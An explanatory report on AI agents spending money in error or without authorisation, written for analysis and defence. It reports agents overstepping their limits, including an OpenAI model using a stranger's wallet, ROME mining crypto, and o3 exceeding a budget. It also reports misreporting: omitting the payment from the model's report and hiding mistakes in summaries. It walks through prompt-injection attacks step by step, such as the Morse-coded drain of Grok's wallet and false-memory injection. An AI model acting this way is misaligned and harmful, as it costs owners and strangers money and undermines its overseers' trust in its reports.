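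Small charges can also add up before an owner notices. Albergotti (2026), in *AI makes mistakes, too*, describes returning from two weeks in Europe to find that OpenAI had been charging him $5 at a time, more than 20 times on some days. After a software fault erased his chats, he had asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to revive an old project, and it got stuck reviewing the same data repeatedly. He had never limited its automatic purchases of credit, and the charges came to just under $500, which OpenAI did not refund.

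Albergotti had agreed to each kind of charge in advance, but would not have approved a hundred of them for repeated work. Codex's explanation was that the agent had taken its prompt "too literally". Codex had written that prompt, and the explanation is again a model's account of an earlier failure. It is clearer that a spending limit was missing, and Albergotti himself says he should have capped the top-ups.

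### What happened when Claude ran a shop

Single cases cannot show whether newer models make fewer of these mistakes. The best evidence from real sales is Project Vend, in which Anthropic and the AI safety company Andon Labs had a Claude model nicknamed Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic describes the shop as a fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Claudius managed the stock and set the prices.

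In *Project Vend*, Willison quotes part of the instructions that told Claudius to make a profit, warned it that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0, and asked it not to order far more than the machine could hold. Claudius could search the web, keep notes, change prices and talk to customers on Slack, the office messaging service.

The trial's first phase used Claude Sonnet 3.7 and, according to The Decoder, lasted a month. Claudius lost money. Employees talked it into giving discounts and into selling tungsten cubes, an office joke, for much less than they cost. Claudius had been told to make a profit but chose prices that guaranteed a loss, unlike an ordinary trading loss, where the market moves against a bet.

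Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers the second phase of an experiment in which an AI agent, Claudius, ran shops. This phase used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5, and grew to shops in San Francisco, New York and London. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for each item, and it could collect payment before placing an order. New instructions also made it research prices and delivery times before answering customers. Its prices went up and its delivery estimates got longer, but both were more realistic.

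Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up the entire revenue from a sale. Seymour denied more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic suspects that the shop made money in spite of Seymour, which ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses.

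Simple arithmetic also remained unreliable. In one message that Anthropic reproduces, Seymour gave a revenue target of $15,000, revenue so far of $2,649.20 and a remaining gap of $12,287.25, which should have been $12,350.80. The $63.55 error does no harm in a progress report, but the same error in a payment would cost money.

The newer models also still made commitments they had no authority to make. An employee proposed fixing a price now for onions to be bought in January. Seymour drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with the shop paying the difference if the price rose. The shop would have owed $140 if the price reached $1 a pound, and the terms set no maximum. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. Claudius also began negotiating to hire an employee as a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum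 wage. It backed off only when someone pointed out that it could not hire people.

| Problem | Second phase |
|---|---|
| Selling stock at a loss | Much rarer |
| Quoting prices and delivery dates without research | Much rarer once instructions required checks |
| Unwise discounts | Down by about 80% |
| Giving up revenue through refunds and credits | More common |
| Accepting customers' unsupported claims | Still happened |
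| Making commitments without authority | Still happened |

These improvements cannot be credited to the better models alone. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) points out that Anthropic changed the model, instructions, tools and roles together, so the trial cannot show how much each change helped. The customers had changed too, and Anthropic says its employees had grown tired of pressing Claudius for deals. Anthropic blames many of the remaining problems on training the models to be helpful, which it believes led them to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice.

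Project Vend also provides little evidence of what an agent would do with a payment card. The trial tested how Claudius priced and gave away stock, but even in the second phase it had no access to a payment interface, so that a person would check each purchase from a supplier for mistakes.

Andon Labs also has a simulated version, Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a vending business for a year of simulated time. IntuitionLabs reports that some models build up substantial net worth in it. This is an improvement on the losses of the first office trial, though the settings are too different for a direct comparison. A good final balance can also hide individual errors. A model that ends the year with $10,000 may have overpaid one supplier by $500, which an owner would want to know when deciding how much to let an agent spend. Anthropic gives the limits of simulations as one reason for running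 a real shop.

### How often does this happen?

Nobody has published a reliable error rate for payments by agents. The OECD's incident monitor and the AI Incident Database both record public cases, usually reported in the press, but neither counts the payments that went right. More entries in a year could mean that agents got worse, more people used them, or reporters became more interested.

The cases that become public are also unrepresentative. Fowler and Albergotti are journalists, Pash and Lan Tian both write blogs, and Lobstar Wilde announced its own mistake to thousands of followers. A company whose agent pays an invoice twice has little reason to tell anyone. Some owners may not notice charges as small as Albergotti's, which were $5 each.

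The handful of cases reported in the news could therefore fit very different error rates. Coinbase claimed 50 million transactions for x402. If one in a million had gone wrong, there would have been 50 errors; at one in 10,000, there would have been 5,000.

Owners can't learn much from a short test either. If an agent makes 1,000 payments without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. That calculation assumes that errors are equally likely at any time, which these cases give some reason to doubt. Lobstar Wilde's transfer and Albergotti's charges both happened after a fault erased the agent's conversation history and the owner restarted the work. Pash thinks his agent is fairly safe when everything works and that the danger comes when something breaks, which a test without a crash would not reveal.

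The companies that run the agents are better placed to measure the rate, because they can compare their logs with customers' complaints. OpenAI admitted in its statement about the eggs that Operator had skipped confirmations on other occasions, but did not say how many.

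## Why would an agent spend money nobody gave it?

Fowler, Albergotti and Pash had each given an agent access to the money it spent. The OpenAI research model that deployed contracts on the Sepolia test network on 26 June 2026 had no money, so it paid the fees from a stranger's wallet.

### How the model came to use the wallet

The model was in the same family as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship before GPT-6 Astra. Deploying contracts was part of its job. Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto* quotes its instructions, which let it "deploy compatible contracts if it could not find existing ones".

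Developers normally get the test ether that pays the fees for free from faucets, services that hand out small amounts. Grigera Naón (2026), in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*, reports that the model turned to accounts whose recovery phrases are publicly known only after it had tried and failed to get free tokens.

The Paypers' *OpenAI model reportedly used testnet crypto wallet without consent* reports that the network charged the wallet only the fees and that the model moved no ether to another wallet. Free Press Journal's *An OpenAI Agent Stole Funds From A Crypto Wallet* notes that OpenAI redacted the amount and the wallet's address, and that nobody has identified the owner.

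It is unclear whether anyone had told the model not to spend from wallets it discovered. The Block writes that the model was not allowed to. But OpenAI, as quoted by Engadget, said only that it "gave no permission to spend funds" from such an account, which is weaker than a ban.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on the models, attributes most misbehaviour in coding work to overeagerness and to reading instructions too permissively. The model assumes that an action is allowed unless someone has explicitly and unambiguously prohibited it.

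One of the card's examples resembles the wallet case, though no money was involved. A user had asked GPT-5.6 Sol to keep a job running on a remote machine, but the job could not read its files in cloud storage. The model searched for stored login credentials, copied them to the remote machine and restarted the job. The user had authorised the job but not that use of the credentials.

### Public, abandoned and worthless

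Protos quotes from the reasoning the model recorded as it worked. The model wrote that the key was public and that the "funds could be stolen anytime". It also addressed whether using them was ethical, writing that they were "effectively abandoned" and that Sepolia was "valueless".

The first reason is wrong because access is not permission. Anyone can spend the money once the key is published, but the money still belongs to whoever put it there. The model's wording hints at a slightly better argument, that a thief would probably have emptied the wallet anyway, but that would also excuse taking a bicycle its owner forgot to lock.

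Nothing published supports the claim that the funds were abandoned. Engadget reports that the model guessed in its notes that someone had left the account open to drain faucets automatically. If the guess was right, somebody was probably still using the account.

The best of the three reasons is that test ether is worthless, since it has no market price. But it is still useful, and the model had just failed to get any from the free faucets. A developer whose test ether was taken would have to go back to those faucets for more.

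OpenAI objected that the model relied on its own estimate of the harm when it needed the owner's permission. Even if that estimate was correct and the payment harmed nobody, the model had no right to make it without permission. An owner can settle the question of permission with a yes or a no, but the estimate of harm came from the same model that needed the money to finish its task, and nobody checked the estimate before the payment.

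The model's written reasons may not be what caused the payment. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the model wrote "We can deploy!" before it returned to the question of ethics, so it seems to have been justifying a decision it had already made.

### Is the case trivial?

There is a fair argument that headlines about theft and robbery exaggerate what happened, since they imply a victim and nobody has found one. The tokens had no price, only fees left the wallet, and no owner has reported a loss. Developers share these recovery phrases for testing, and many would expect any funds in such accounts to disappear. The model was a research version with no customers, and a human programmer stuck on the same task might have done the same.

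Even so, the model raised the question of permission unprompted, then went ahead without getting it. Lobstar Wilde, by contrast, apparently never noticed anything wrong with its transfer. An instruction to consider who owns the money might have prevented some of the earlier mistakes, but it would have added little for the first model, which had already considered the question.

What the model would have done with real money is less certain. Free Press Journal repeats the claim that it would have taken real ether on Ethereum's main network. That is possible, but one of the model's three reasons would no longer have applied. OpenAI also warns in the system card that a model may act carelessly because it mistakenly believes it is in a toy environment. OpenAI could test how the model treats real money by repeating the task on a simulated main network and changing one fact at a time, such as whether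 the money has a price or whether the account shows recent use.

An older test suggests that worthlessness isn't necessary. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, gave OpenAI's o3 a strict budget of 100 units of computing power for an urgent task. The model raised one allocation to 500 units and concealed the change in its report, according to The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI*. The scenario was artificial, but the limit was explicit, so o3 could not have inferred permission from the lack of a rule.

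OpenAI measures whether its models ask for confirmation before financial transactions. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.98 out of 1, against 1.00 for GPT-5.5. The test covers computer use, in which a model operates software much as a person would. A fee that a script pays while deploying code may differ greatly from the purchases in the test, so the high score is weak evidence about cases like this one.

### What the model left out of its report

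In its final report, the model wrote that the deployment had succeeded but did not mention the wallet. Engadget writes that the agent "hid the act", while OpenAI writes only that the model did not disclose it. Hiding the payment implies that the model considered mentioning it and decided not to, and none of the published quotations show this. A short summary of a coding task might also leave out who paid a tiny fee without any intent to hide it.

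According to CoinGape's *Sam Altman's OpenAI Reveals Its AI Agent Stole Funds*, the same report mentioned that a trading button remained locked. If so, there is reason to doubt that the omission was only for brevity, since the report included a minor flaw in the app but left out the use of someone else's money. However, the article is garbled in places, so it is weak evidence.

Other evidence about the model's honesty is mixed. In simulated ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. But in September 2026, according to The Paypers, OpenAI disclosed a case in which GPT-5.6 Sol had inserted instructions into task summaries to conceal mistakes from users, which is much clearer concealment than leaving out a fee.

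OpenAI discovered the payment on 25 September, 91 days after it happened, when it expanded its monitoring and reviewed earlier runs. Forlini counts 19 incidents on OpenAI's public disclosure page and reports a similar delay for most of them, which took place in May or June but came to light months later.

Ordinary bookkeeping would not have found the payment sooner, because no OpenAI account had lost money and the fee was recorded on the blockchain under a stranger's address. A spending cap on a wallet assigned to the agent would not have caught it either. Somebody had to examine the logs, and nothing in the agent's final report suggested a need to. An owner who relies on an agent's summaries has no way to detect this kind of spending.

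### The agent that mined cryptocurrency during training

*Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report from an Alibaba-affiliated team, describes how the team's experimental agent, ROME, mined cryptocurrency without authorisation. The report drew press attention in March 2026. The mining was discovered early one morning, when Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the servers used to train ROME. The violations included attempts to reach internal network resources and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining, in which computers perform calculations to earn coins.

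The team first suspected a configuration error or a break-in. But the alerts kept returning at irregular times across separate training runs. The team compared the alerts with its training records and found that the suspicious traffic always coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The logs for those episodes showed that the agent had started the relevant steps itself. It had also connected to an outside computer in a way that could bypass some of the network's defences.

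The team observed the traffic, the matching times, the agent's tool calls and the diversion of graphics processors from training to mining. It also reports that the task prompts neither requested nor required the mining. The team inferred that such actions emerged as "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning. An instrumental action serves a further goal, but the team doesn't identify a goal that mining would have served.

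Another possible explanation is that the agent ran or copied a mining program it came across, since ROME's training material drew on more than 20,000 software repositories. The team says the agent took the initiative, which makes this less likely, but the team's account includes no log excerpts that outsiders could check. It also omits the amount mined, the currency and where any proceeds went.

The team lost computing time it had meant for training. Axios reports that the team tightened its restrictions afterwards and changed the training process.

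### How training can reward an unauthorised payment

In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts tasks many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely. For coding tasks, the grader often checks only the result, such as whether the finished program passes its tests. If a task requires a fee, an attempt that pays it with someone else's money scores higher than one that stops because there is no money, unless the grader also checks how the agent paid.

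A simple model shows how often the grader has to catch unauthorised payments to stop them from raising the agent's average score. Suppose the agent scores 0 if it stops and reports that it lacks the funds. If it finishes the task with unauthorised money, it scores 1 when the grader misses the payment and −k when the grader catches it. If the grader catches a share d of such payments, the agent's average score for using unauthorised money is (1 − d) − dk, which is above 0 whenever d is less than 1/(1 + k).

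With a penalty of 1, training favours the shortcut unless the grader catches at least half of the payments. With a penalty of 9, catching a tenth is enough. If the grader gives caught attempts 0 instead of a penalty, training favours the shortcut at any detection rate below 100%. If the grader also reads the agent's own report, admitting the payment there makes detection more likely, so training would favour leaving it out.

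Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award-winning computer scientist, has proposed this mechanism to explain why OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. When the scoring program misses the cheating, he wrote, "it pays out anyway, and such cheats become more likely next time". His essay appeared two weeks before OpenAI discovered the wallet payment, so it offers no direct evidence about the payment.

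In a second June incident, an OpenAI model got past a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds, after repeatedly questioning whether this was ethical. Forlini reports that the automated grader did not consistently flag the behaviour and marked some responses correct. This shows that a grader can reward a task completed by unauthorised means.

Press coverage of the wallet case doesn't give the score. Engadget and Free Press Journal report that the run was part of training, while both Fortune articles call it a test. If it was a test, the score would not have changed the model, although earlier training could still have taught it the shortcut.

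OpenAI has also found that GPT-5.6 Sol is more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions that users would strongly object to, though it still does so rarely. OpenAI suspects that greater persistence is partly responsible, and says the effect can be stronger when the instructions emphasise persistence. This is consistent with the mechanism but doesn't prove it.

Both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have cheated to complete tasks. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Those numbers depend on what each company chose to publish, so they cannot show whose models cheat more.

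The mechanism explains the wallet payment better than ROME's mining. The payment removed an obstacle to finishing the task, but the mining did not, so a grader that checked only results would not have scored an attempt higher for including it. Training could still have reinforced the mining by accident, because it can strengthen everything an agent did in a successful attempt, including steps that contributed nothing. The scores of the attempts that included mining would help show whether this happened.

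### Do these agents want money?

The reward explanation doesn't require an agent to want money. An agent may get money to pay a fee for the same reason it would get a missing software file, which is that it can't finish the task otherwise. The claim that agents want money is stronger and predicts different behaviour.

| Test | If the agent only wants to finish the task | If the agent seeks money for its own sake |
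|---|---|---|
| Give it enough money for the task | It stops looking for other funds | It keeps looking |
| Leave a large balance within reach | It takes what the task needs | It takes more |
| Let the task end | It leaves any remaining funds alone | It moves them or returns for them later |

The wallet case only weakly fits the middle column. The model paid the fees and moved nothing else, but Protos describes the balance as just enough for the deployment, so there may have been little left to take. An agent seeking money would also have little reason to take test ether.

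ROME's mining looks more like seeking money, because the task didn't need any. The most useful missing fact is where the proceeds went. If the agent created an account for them and returned to it in later episodes, that would be good evidence that it was seeking money. If the proceeds went to an address already written into a mining program, the agent more likely ran someone else's code.

OpenAI reserves its highest severity level for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. It reports in the system card that it had not observed any such actions by GPT-5.6 Sol, but the card is dated 9 July, before OpenAI noticed the wallet payment.

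An agent that treats money only as a means can still cost a stranger a lot of money, since many tasks involve a fee. Its developers can remedy this by funding the task properly or by rewarding the agent for stopping when the money runs out. These remedies would not work on an agent that pursued money for its own sake.

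## How do outsiders get an agent to pay them?

Outsiders have gotten agents to pay, usually by writing something that the agent, or a program connected to it, treated as an instruction. They don't need the private key or the owner's password, only a component that can move money and accepts text from another component that anyone can influence. The OpenAI research model's spending from a stranger's wallet was different, because nobody tricked the model into it.

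### The confused deputy

Computer security researchers call this the confused deputy problem. A confused deputy is a program that has its own authority, acts on other people's requests, and can be led to use that authority for a purpose that whoever granted it didn't intend. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time.

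Tymshare's compiler let users name a file to receive debugging output. The company had also given the compiler permission to write to files in a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The same directory held the billing records. When a user named the billing file as the place for debugging output, the compiler overwrote it. The compiler's permissions allowed this, although the user's did not.

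Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user and the company. The compiler had no way to specify which one applied when it opened a file. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some programs turned out to need more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. Under that system, the user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the billing file, not just the file's name.

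Language models make the problem harder because the owner's instructions and an outsider's text reach the model as a single stream. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, conjectures that persistent attackers will always get around defences that rely on the model to tell the two apart. Attackers have got around such defences so far, but the paper does not prove that they always will.

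### The drain of Grok's wallet

The attack on Grok's Bankr wallet on 4 May 2026 involved two deputies in a row. Grok could post from an account that Bankrbot obeyed, and Bankrbot could move the wallet's money. Press reports describe four steps:

1. The attacker sent the wallet a Bankr Club Membership NFT, a one-of-a-kind token that marks its holder as a member of Bankr's programme for power users. This widened what the wallet could do.
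2. The attacker posted a message to Grok on X, with a payment instruction disguised in Morse code.
3. Grok decoded the message and published the result in a reply that tagged Bankrbot.
4. Bankrbot treated the reply as a command from the wallet's owner and sent 3 billion DRB to the attacker.

The last step is the best documented, because Live Bitcoin News' *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok's Wallet* identifies the transaction on the blockchain. The post to Grok is gone, so CryptoSlate relied on other users' descriptions of it. CryptoSlate treats the membership token as only part of the explanation.

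If the reports about the token are right, Bankr had tied a permission to a token that a stranger could supply. Anyone can send a token to a blockchain address without the recipient's approval. Bankr had a similar weakness in March 2025, when someone else sent Grok's wallet the tokens it needed to launch DRB.

Estimates of the loss range from $150,000 to $200,000. Despite its title, BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* values the tokens at about $174,000 at the time of the transfer, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* gives about $200,000. These estimates are plausible, since the tokens made up 3% of DRB's original supply of 100 billion, and that share would have been worth $183,000 at the market value of $6.1 million recorded on 19 May. The attacker sold the tokens almost immediately and deleted the X account.

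Reports also differ on how much was returned. Bankr's founder, Deployer, said that 80% had been returned and that the DRB community would discuss the rest. According to a Cryptopolitan report republished by the crypto exchange MEXC, everything was returned to the wallet, converted into ether and a stablecoin. The 80% figure is more credible because a full return would have left nothing to discuss, but the rest may have been returned later. The DRB Task Force, a group within the token's community, called the incident theft. BeInCrypto reports that the group claimed the attacker offered to return the money only after community members had obtained his personal details.

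Bankr's team said that it held no keys to the wallet and that whoever controlled Grok's X account controlled the wallet. But the attacker never logged in to that account and only had to influence what Grok posted.

### Why the block on Grok no longer held

Bankr had stopped its bot from answering Grok in March 2025, after the token launches and the theft of Grok's trading fees. According to Deployer, developers later rewrote the bot and did not carry the block over. CryptoSlate does not say how long the wallet was exposed. Before the new version went live, an automated test could have caught the omission by sending a payment command from Grok's account and checking that Bankrbot refused it.

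Bankless puts the loss in the first theft from Grok's wallet at about 4 ETH, which doesn't fit claims that the earlier exploit was larger. That amount would have been worth $150,000 only at $37,500 per ether, many times the price at the time. A loss of several hundred thousand dollars would also have exceeded the wallet's total earnings by about 10 March 2025, which BlockTempo put at $182,600.

After the May drain, Bankr restored the block in a stronger form. But blocking one account doesn't protect other automated accounts that have Bankr wallets and repeat what strangers write. Bankr also pointed users to optional controls. Two restrict API keys, the credentials other software uses to connect to Bankr, and would not have stopped an attack that came through a public reply. A third lets an account's owner disable transactions triggered by replies on X. It would have stopped the attack, but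 someone has to turn it on, and Deployer said nobody at xAI administered Grok's wallet.

### The attack on Bankr's users

Later in May, an attacker got into 14 wallets on Bankr's platform. Bankr halted transactions as a precaution before it knew how many wallets were affected, and promised to repay the users in full, according to BeInCrypto's *Bankr Joins May Hack Wave With 14-Wallets Breached*. The investigation was still open at that point, and Bankr had not confirmed a cause.

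The timing suggests prompt injection, but stolen logins, leaked API keys or a flaw in the wallet software could also have caused the attack. Bankr's logs could help distinguish these explanations by showing how each transfer request arrived. A request from a public post would suggest prompt injection, while one made with a user's API key would suggest a stolen credential. Without that evidence, the attack should not count as another case of an agent tricked into paying.

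### False memories

An outsider can also plant a false instruction long before the payment it affects. Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, tested this on ElizaOS, free software for running crypto agents. They connected an agent to X and gave it a wallet. When another account replied asking for 0.001 ETH, the agent sent it, first on the Sepolia test network and then on Ethereum's main network. Marking outside text as data and telling the model not to follow commands in it stopped this attack.

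The researchers then posted a message on the chat service Discord containing invented conversation history. ElizaOS saved it in a memory shared across all its users and services. When a user later asked on X for a transfer, the agent sent test ether to the researchers' address. The user's request was genuine, so screening it for suspicious text would have found nothing.

Patlan and colleagues built a simulation to measure how often such attacks work, and tested four models from OpenAI and Anthropic in it. The simulation has 135 multi-step tasks, such as transferring tokens, trading and voting, and 564 attacks on them. Instructions hidden in retrieved data almost never worked on Claude Sonnet 3.7, the newest of the four models. Attacks that used false memories still succeeded 55.1% of the time against the most advanced reasoning model in the test.

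That figure overstates the risk of a complete attack, because the researchers planted the false memories themselves. A real attacker would first have to get one stored. The tested models are also old now. Extra training helped on simpler, single-step tasks, where it cut the attack success rate against a small open model from 85.1% to 1.7%. It is unclear how well this would work against attackers who adapted to the training.

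### Do newer models resist better?

*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) ran OpenClaw, the software behind Lobstar Wilde, on a real server with test email and chat accounts and a Solana wallet holding a small balance. It tried 169 attacks on each of five models. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.6 (10.7%) and most often against Gemini 3.1 Pro (29.6%). Those rates cover five goals, including stealing files and disabling a firewall, and only one was a crypto transfer.

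An attack's success depended more on the channel than on the model. Attacks through group chats succeeded every time against all five models, while attacks through a public web page failed every time against four of them. Three of the 15 group-chat attacks on each model asked for a transfer, so every model sent money to an attacker. OpenClaw had passed other group members' messages to the model as if its own user had written them. Bankrbot made a similar mistake when it treated Grok's reply as an order from the wallet's owner.

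In a public competition, 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts to inject instructions into agents running on 13 models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. A model's family and training predicted its resistance better than its general capability did, so a more capable model is not necessarily safer.

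Even the lowest of these rates can be a problem when attackers can retry. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%. Real attempts aren't independent, because an attacker who finds a method that works will use it again.

For *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) collected 4,371 messages that people, many of them competing for prizes, had written to trick a simulated bank's payment agent, and replayed them to 14 models. Where the bank's rules allowed payments only to listed recipients, the models paid someone else in 140 of 76,842 runs, or 0.18%. In 112 of those 140 runs, the attacker's message included a forged notice that the recipient had already passed a verification check.

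That trick fooled seven models, including two of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, but not GPT-6 Astra or any of the Claude models. This is some evidence that newer models are harder to fool, though OpenAI's input filter blocked some of the messages before they reached Astra. The attackers had also written their messages for a different agent, so new attacks aimed at these models might work better.

*Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 and a smaller Claude Haiku model with a wallet on a test blockchain. Six of the ten tasks contained a trap:

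| Trap | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice with the attacker's address | Ignored it | Ignored it |
| Promoted fake trading pool | Ignored it | Ignored it |
| Added "fee" in a price quote | Traded without paying it | Declined the whole task |
| Token giveaway designed to drain the wallet | Declined | Tried to follow it |
| Post requesting a transfer of ownership | Declined | Tried to follow it |
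| Fake bridge in the documentation | Proposed a deposit | Proposed a deposit |

Each model was tested on each trap only once and had been told that the blockchain was for research, which may have made it more careful. Still, the results suggest that better resistance would not stop every trap. The task included using a bridge, a service that moves tokens between blockchains. The agent was trying to do what its user wanted but had the wrong address, so there was no suspicious order to refuse.

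### Keeping permission out of the text

A better model makes these failures less frequent, but an owner still needs a way to catch the rest. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes treating the model as untrusted and enforcing rules outside it. An authorised user, administrator or developer sets the rules, and outside content cannot expand what they allow. Grok's wallet violated this principle twice, when a stranger's gift reportedly expanded its privileges and when a stranger's text became a payment order.

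Under Hardy's remedy, a post can describe a payment but should not authorize it. For Grok's wallet, xAI could have issued Bankr a separate credential that allowed payments to certain recipients up to a set amount. The attacker could still have got Grok to publish a payment command, but no credential would have authorized the payment.

This would make Bankr less appealing, since its product lets people move money just by posting. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also acknowledges that rules for agents are hard to write, because an agent's task can change during a conversation and software must turn loosely worded requests into exact permissions.

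Signing payments doesn't by itself stop outsiders from manipulating what an agent buys. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) tested Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which uses signed records of what a user has authorised. Instructions hidden in a product listing got that product ranked first in all ten trials. The resulting payments were cryptographically valid because the manipulation happened before anything was signed.

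Uchibeke also replayed the attacks after adding a check between the model and the payment tool. The check compared each recipient with the permitted list, and none of the 69,297 completed runs produced a payment to anyone not on it. The forged notice no longer helped the attacker, because the check did not read the conversation. His company makes the check and the bank was simulated, so the result needs independent confirmation with real payments.

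The check also allowed payments to permitted recipients in 25,370 runs, even though every run began with a message from someone trying to manipulate the agent. Those payments followed the bank's rules, but a recipient can be on the permitted list without being owed the money. A dishonest supplier already on the list could send a false invoice and get paid.

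## Why do losses grow when execution is automated and fast?

When a false invoice fools an agent once, the agent's owner loses one payment. If the agent keeps falling for the same trick or repeating the same mistake, the loss grows until somebody notices and stops the agent, and software can make far more payments in that time than a person can.

### A simple estimate

Three numbers give a rough estimate of the loss:

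loss = actions per second × value lost per action × seconds until the agent stops

The last number includes the time to notice the error and the time to halt the agent. The total loss can't exceed the money the agent can access, or a spending cap if something outside the model enforces one. Engineers use "blast radius" to mean the most that one failure can cost before someone stops it.

Suppose a company's supplier list has the wrong bank account for one supplier, so every $50 payment to that supplier goes to a stranger. A clerk would make one such payment every two minutes, while an agent would make two per second. In both cases, someone notices the error and stops the payments after ten minutes.

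| Who pays | Wrong payments | Loss | Time taken to lose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 5 | $250 | 10 minutes |
| Agent | 1,200 | $60,000 | 10 minutes |
| Agent with $20,000 within reach | 400 | $20,000 | 200 seconds |
| Agent with a $1,000 cap | 20 | $1,000 | 10 seconds |

Someone would have to stop the agent within 2.5 seconds to limit its loss to the clerk's $250. Once an agent has emptied a $20,000 account, the loss is the same whether the owner reacts after ten minutes or ten hours.

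An agent may be able to spend credit as well as existing funds. Amazon Web Services bills customers for computing they have already used, so the agent that tried to index the hobby network DN42 had no prepaid balance to run out of. Albergotti's automatic top-ups had a similar effect because each one gave the agent more to spend.

Speed was not the main problem in the agent cases described so far. The DN42 agent spent less than 8 cents a second but ran for a day, so the total reached $6,531. Albergotti's charges built up even more slowly. Lobstar Wilde gave away its tokens in one transfer, which would have lost just as much if a person had made it by hand. The best record of how speed increases losses comes from a stockbroker.

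### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, trading software at the American broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders. The software followed fixed rules and contained no AI model. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC's) findings, which Knight neither admitted nor denied.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had stopped Power Peg from sending more orders once the customer's original order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

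In July 2012 Knight set out to install new code on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check. The new code reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg.

When the market opened on 1 August, customers' orders arrived with that setting switched on. Seven servers handled them correctly, but on the eighth the setting started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer had a working counter. The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others, which it would have to buy back. It lost more than $460 million.

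The loss averaged about $115 per trade, which most brokers could ignore. But the router made roughly 1,500 trades a second, so losses averaged about $170,000 a second.

Knight had a chance to prevent all of it before the market opened at 9:30. Starting at 8:01 that morning, one of its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they came in.

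After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in one of the firm's accounts. Their monitoring tool did not show the account's limit, sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block orders. The router added an average of about $2.5 million of unwanted positions every second that morning, so an enforced limit would have stopped it in about a second.

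The router kept trading while the staff looked for the cause. In one attempt at a fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. New orders then started Power Peg on those servers too. The SEC faulted Knight for giving its technicians no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

An AI agent that writes a separate tool call for each payment would be much slower than Knight's router, because the model has to generate text every time. But an agent that can write code can put the payment in a loop, which runs as fast as any other program. Finding the cause of an error might also be harder. Knight's router made the same mistake every time, but an agent may behave differently when given the same task twice, so engineers may struggle to reproduce the error.

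### Pauses, retries and loops

A person about to send 52 million tokens to a stranger may hesitate before confirming the transfer. An AI agent can go from a wrong conclusion to a signed transaction without that pause. Lobstar Wilde's transfer is an example, but it doesn't show that agents are worse than people in this respect, since people also send wrong amounts.

A pause helps only if someone uses it to stop a bad action. Knight's staff had almost an hour and a half between the first email and the opening of the market, but they didn't act on the warning. The OpenAI research model considered whether to use a stranger's wallet and went ahead. In Project Vend, the manager approved most of Claudius's requests for leniency.

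Retries can also turn one mistake into several. Suppose an agent sends a payment and the connection fails before the confirmation arrives. The agent can't tell whether the payment went through, so it pays again. Ethereum numbers each account's transactions so that the same signed transaction can't run twice, but an agent can still sign a new transaction for the same bill. A payment system can prevent the duplicate payment by giving each bill its own reference and refusing to pay the same reference twice.

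Albergotti's charges for Codex's repeated work are the closest example from an AI agent. Knight's failure is analogous to duplicate payments because another part of its system had recorded that the customers' orders were filled, but that information never reached the router.

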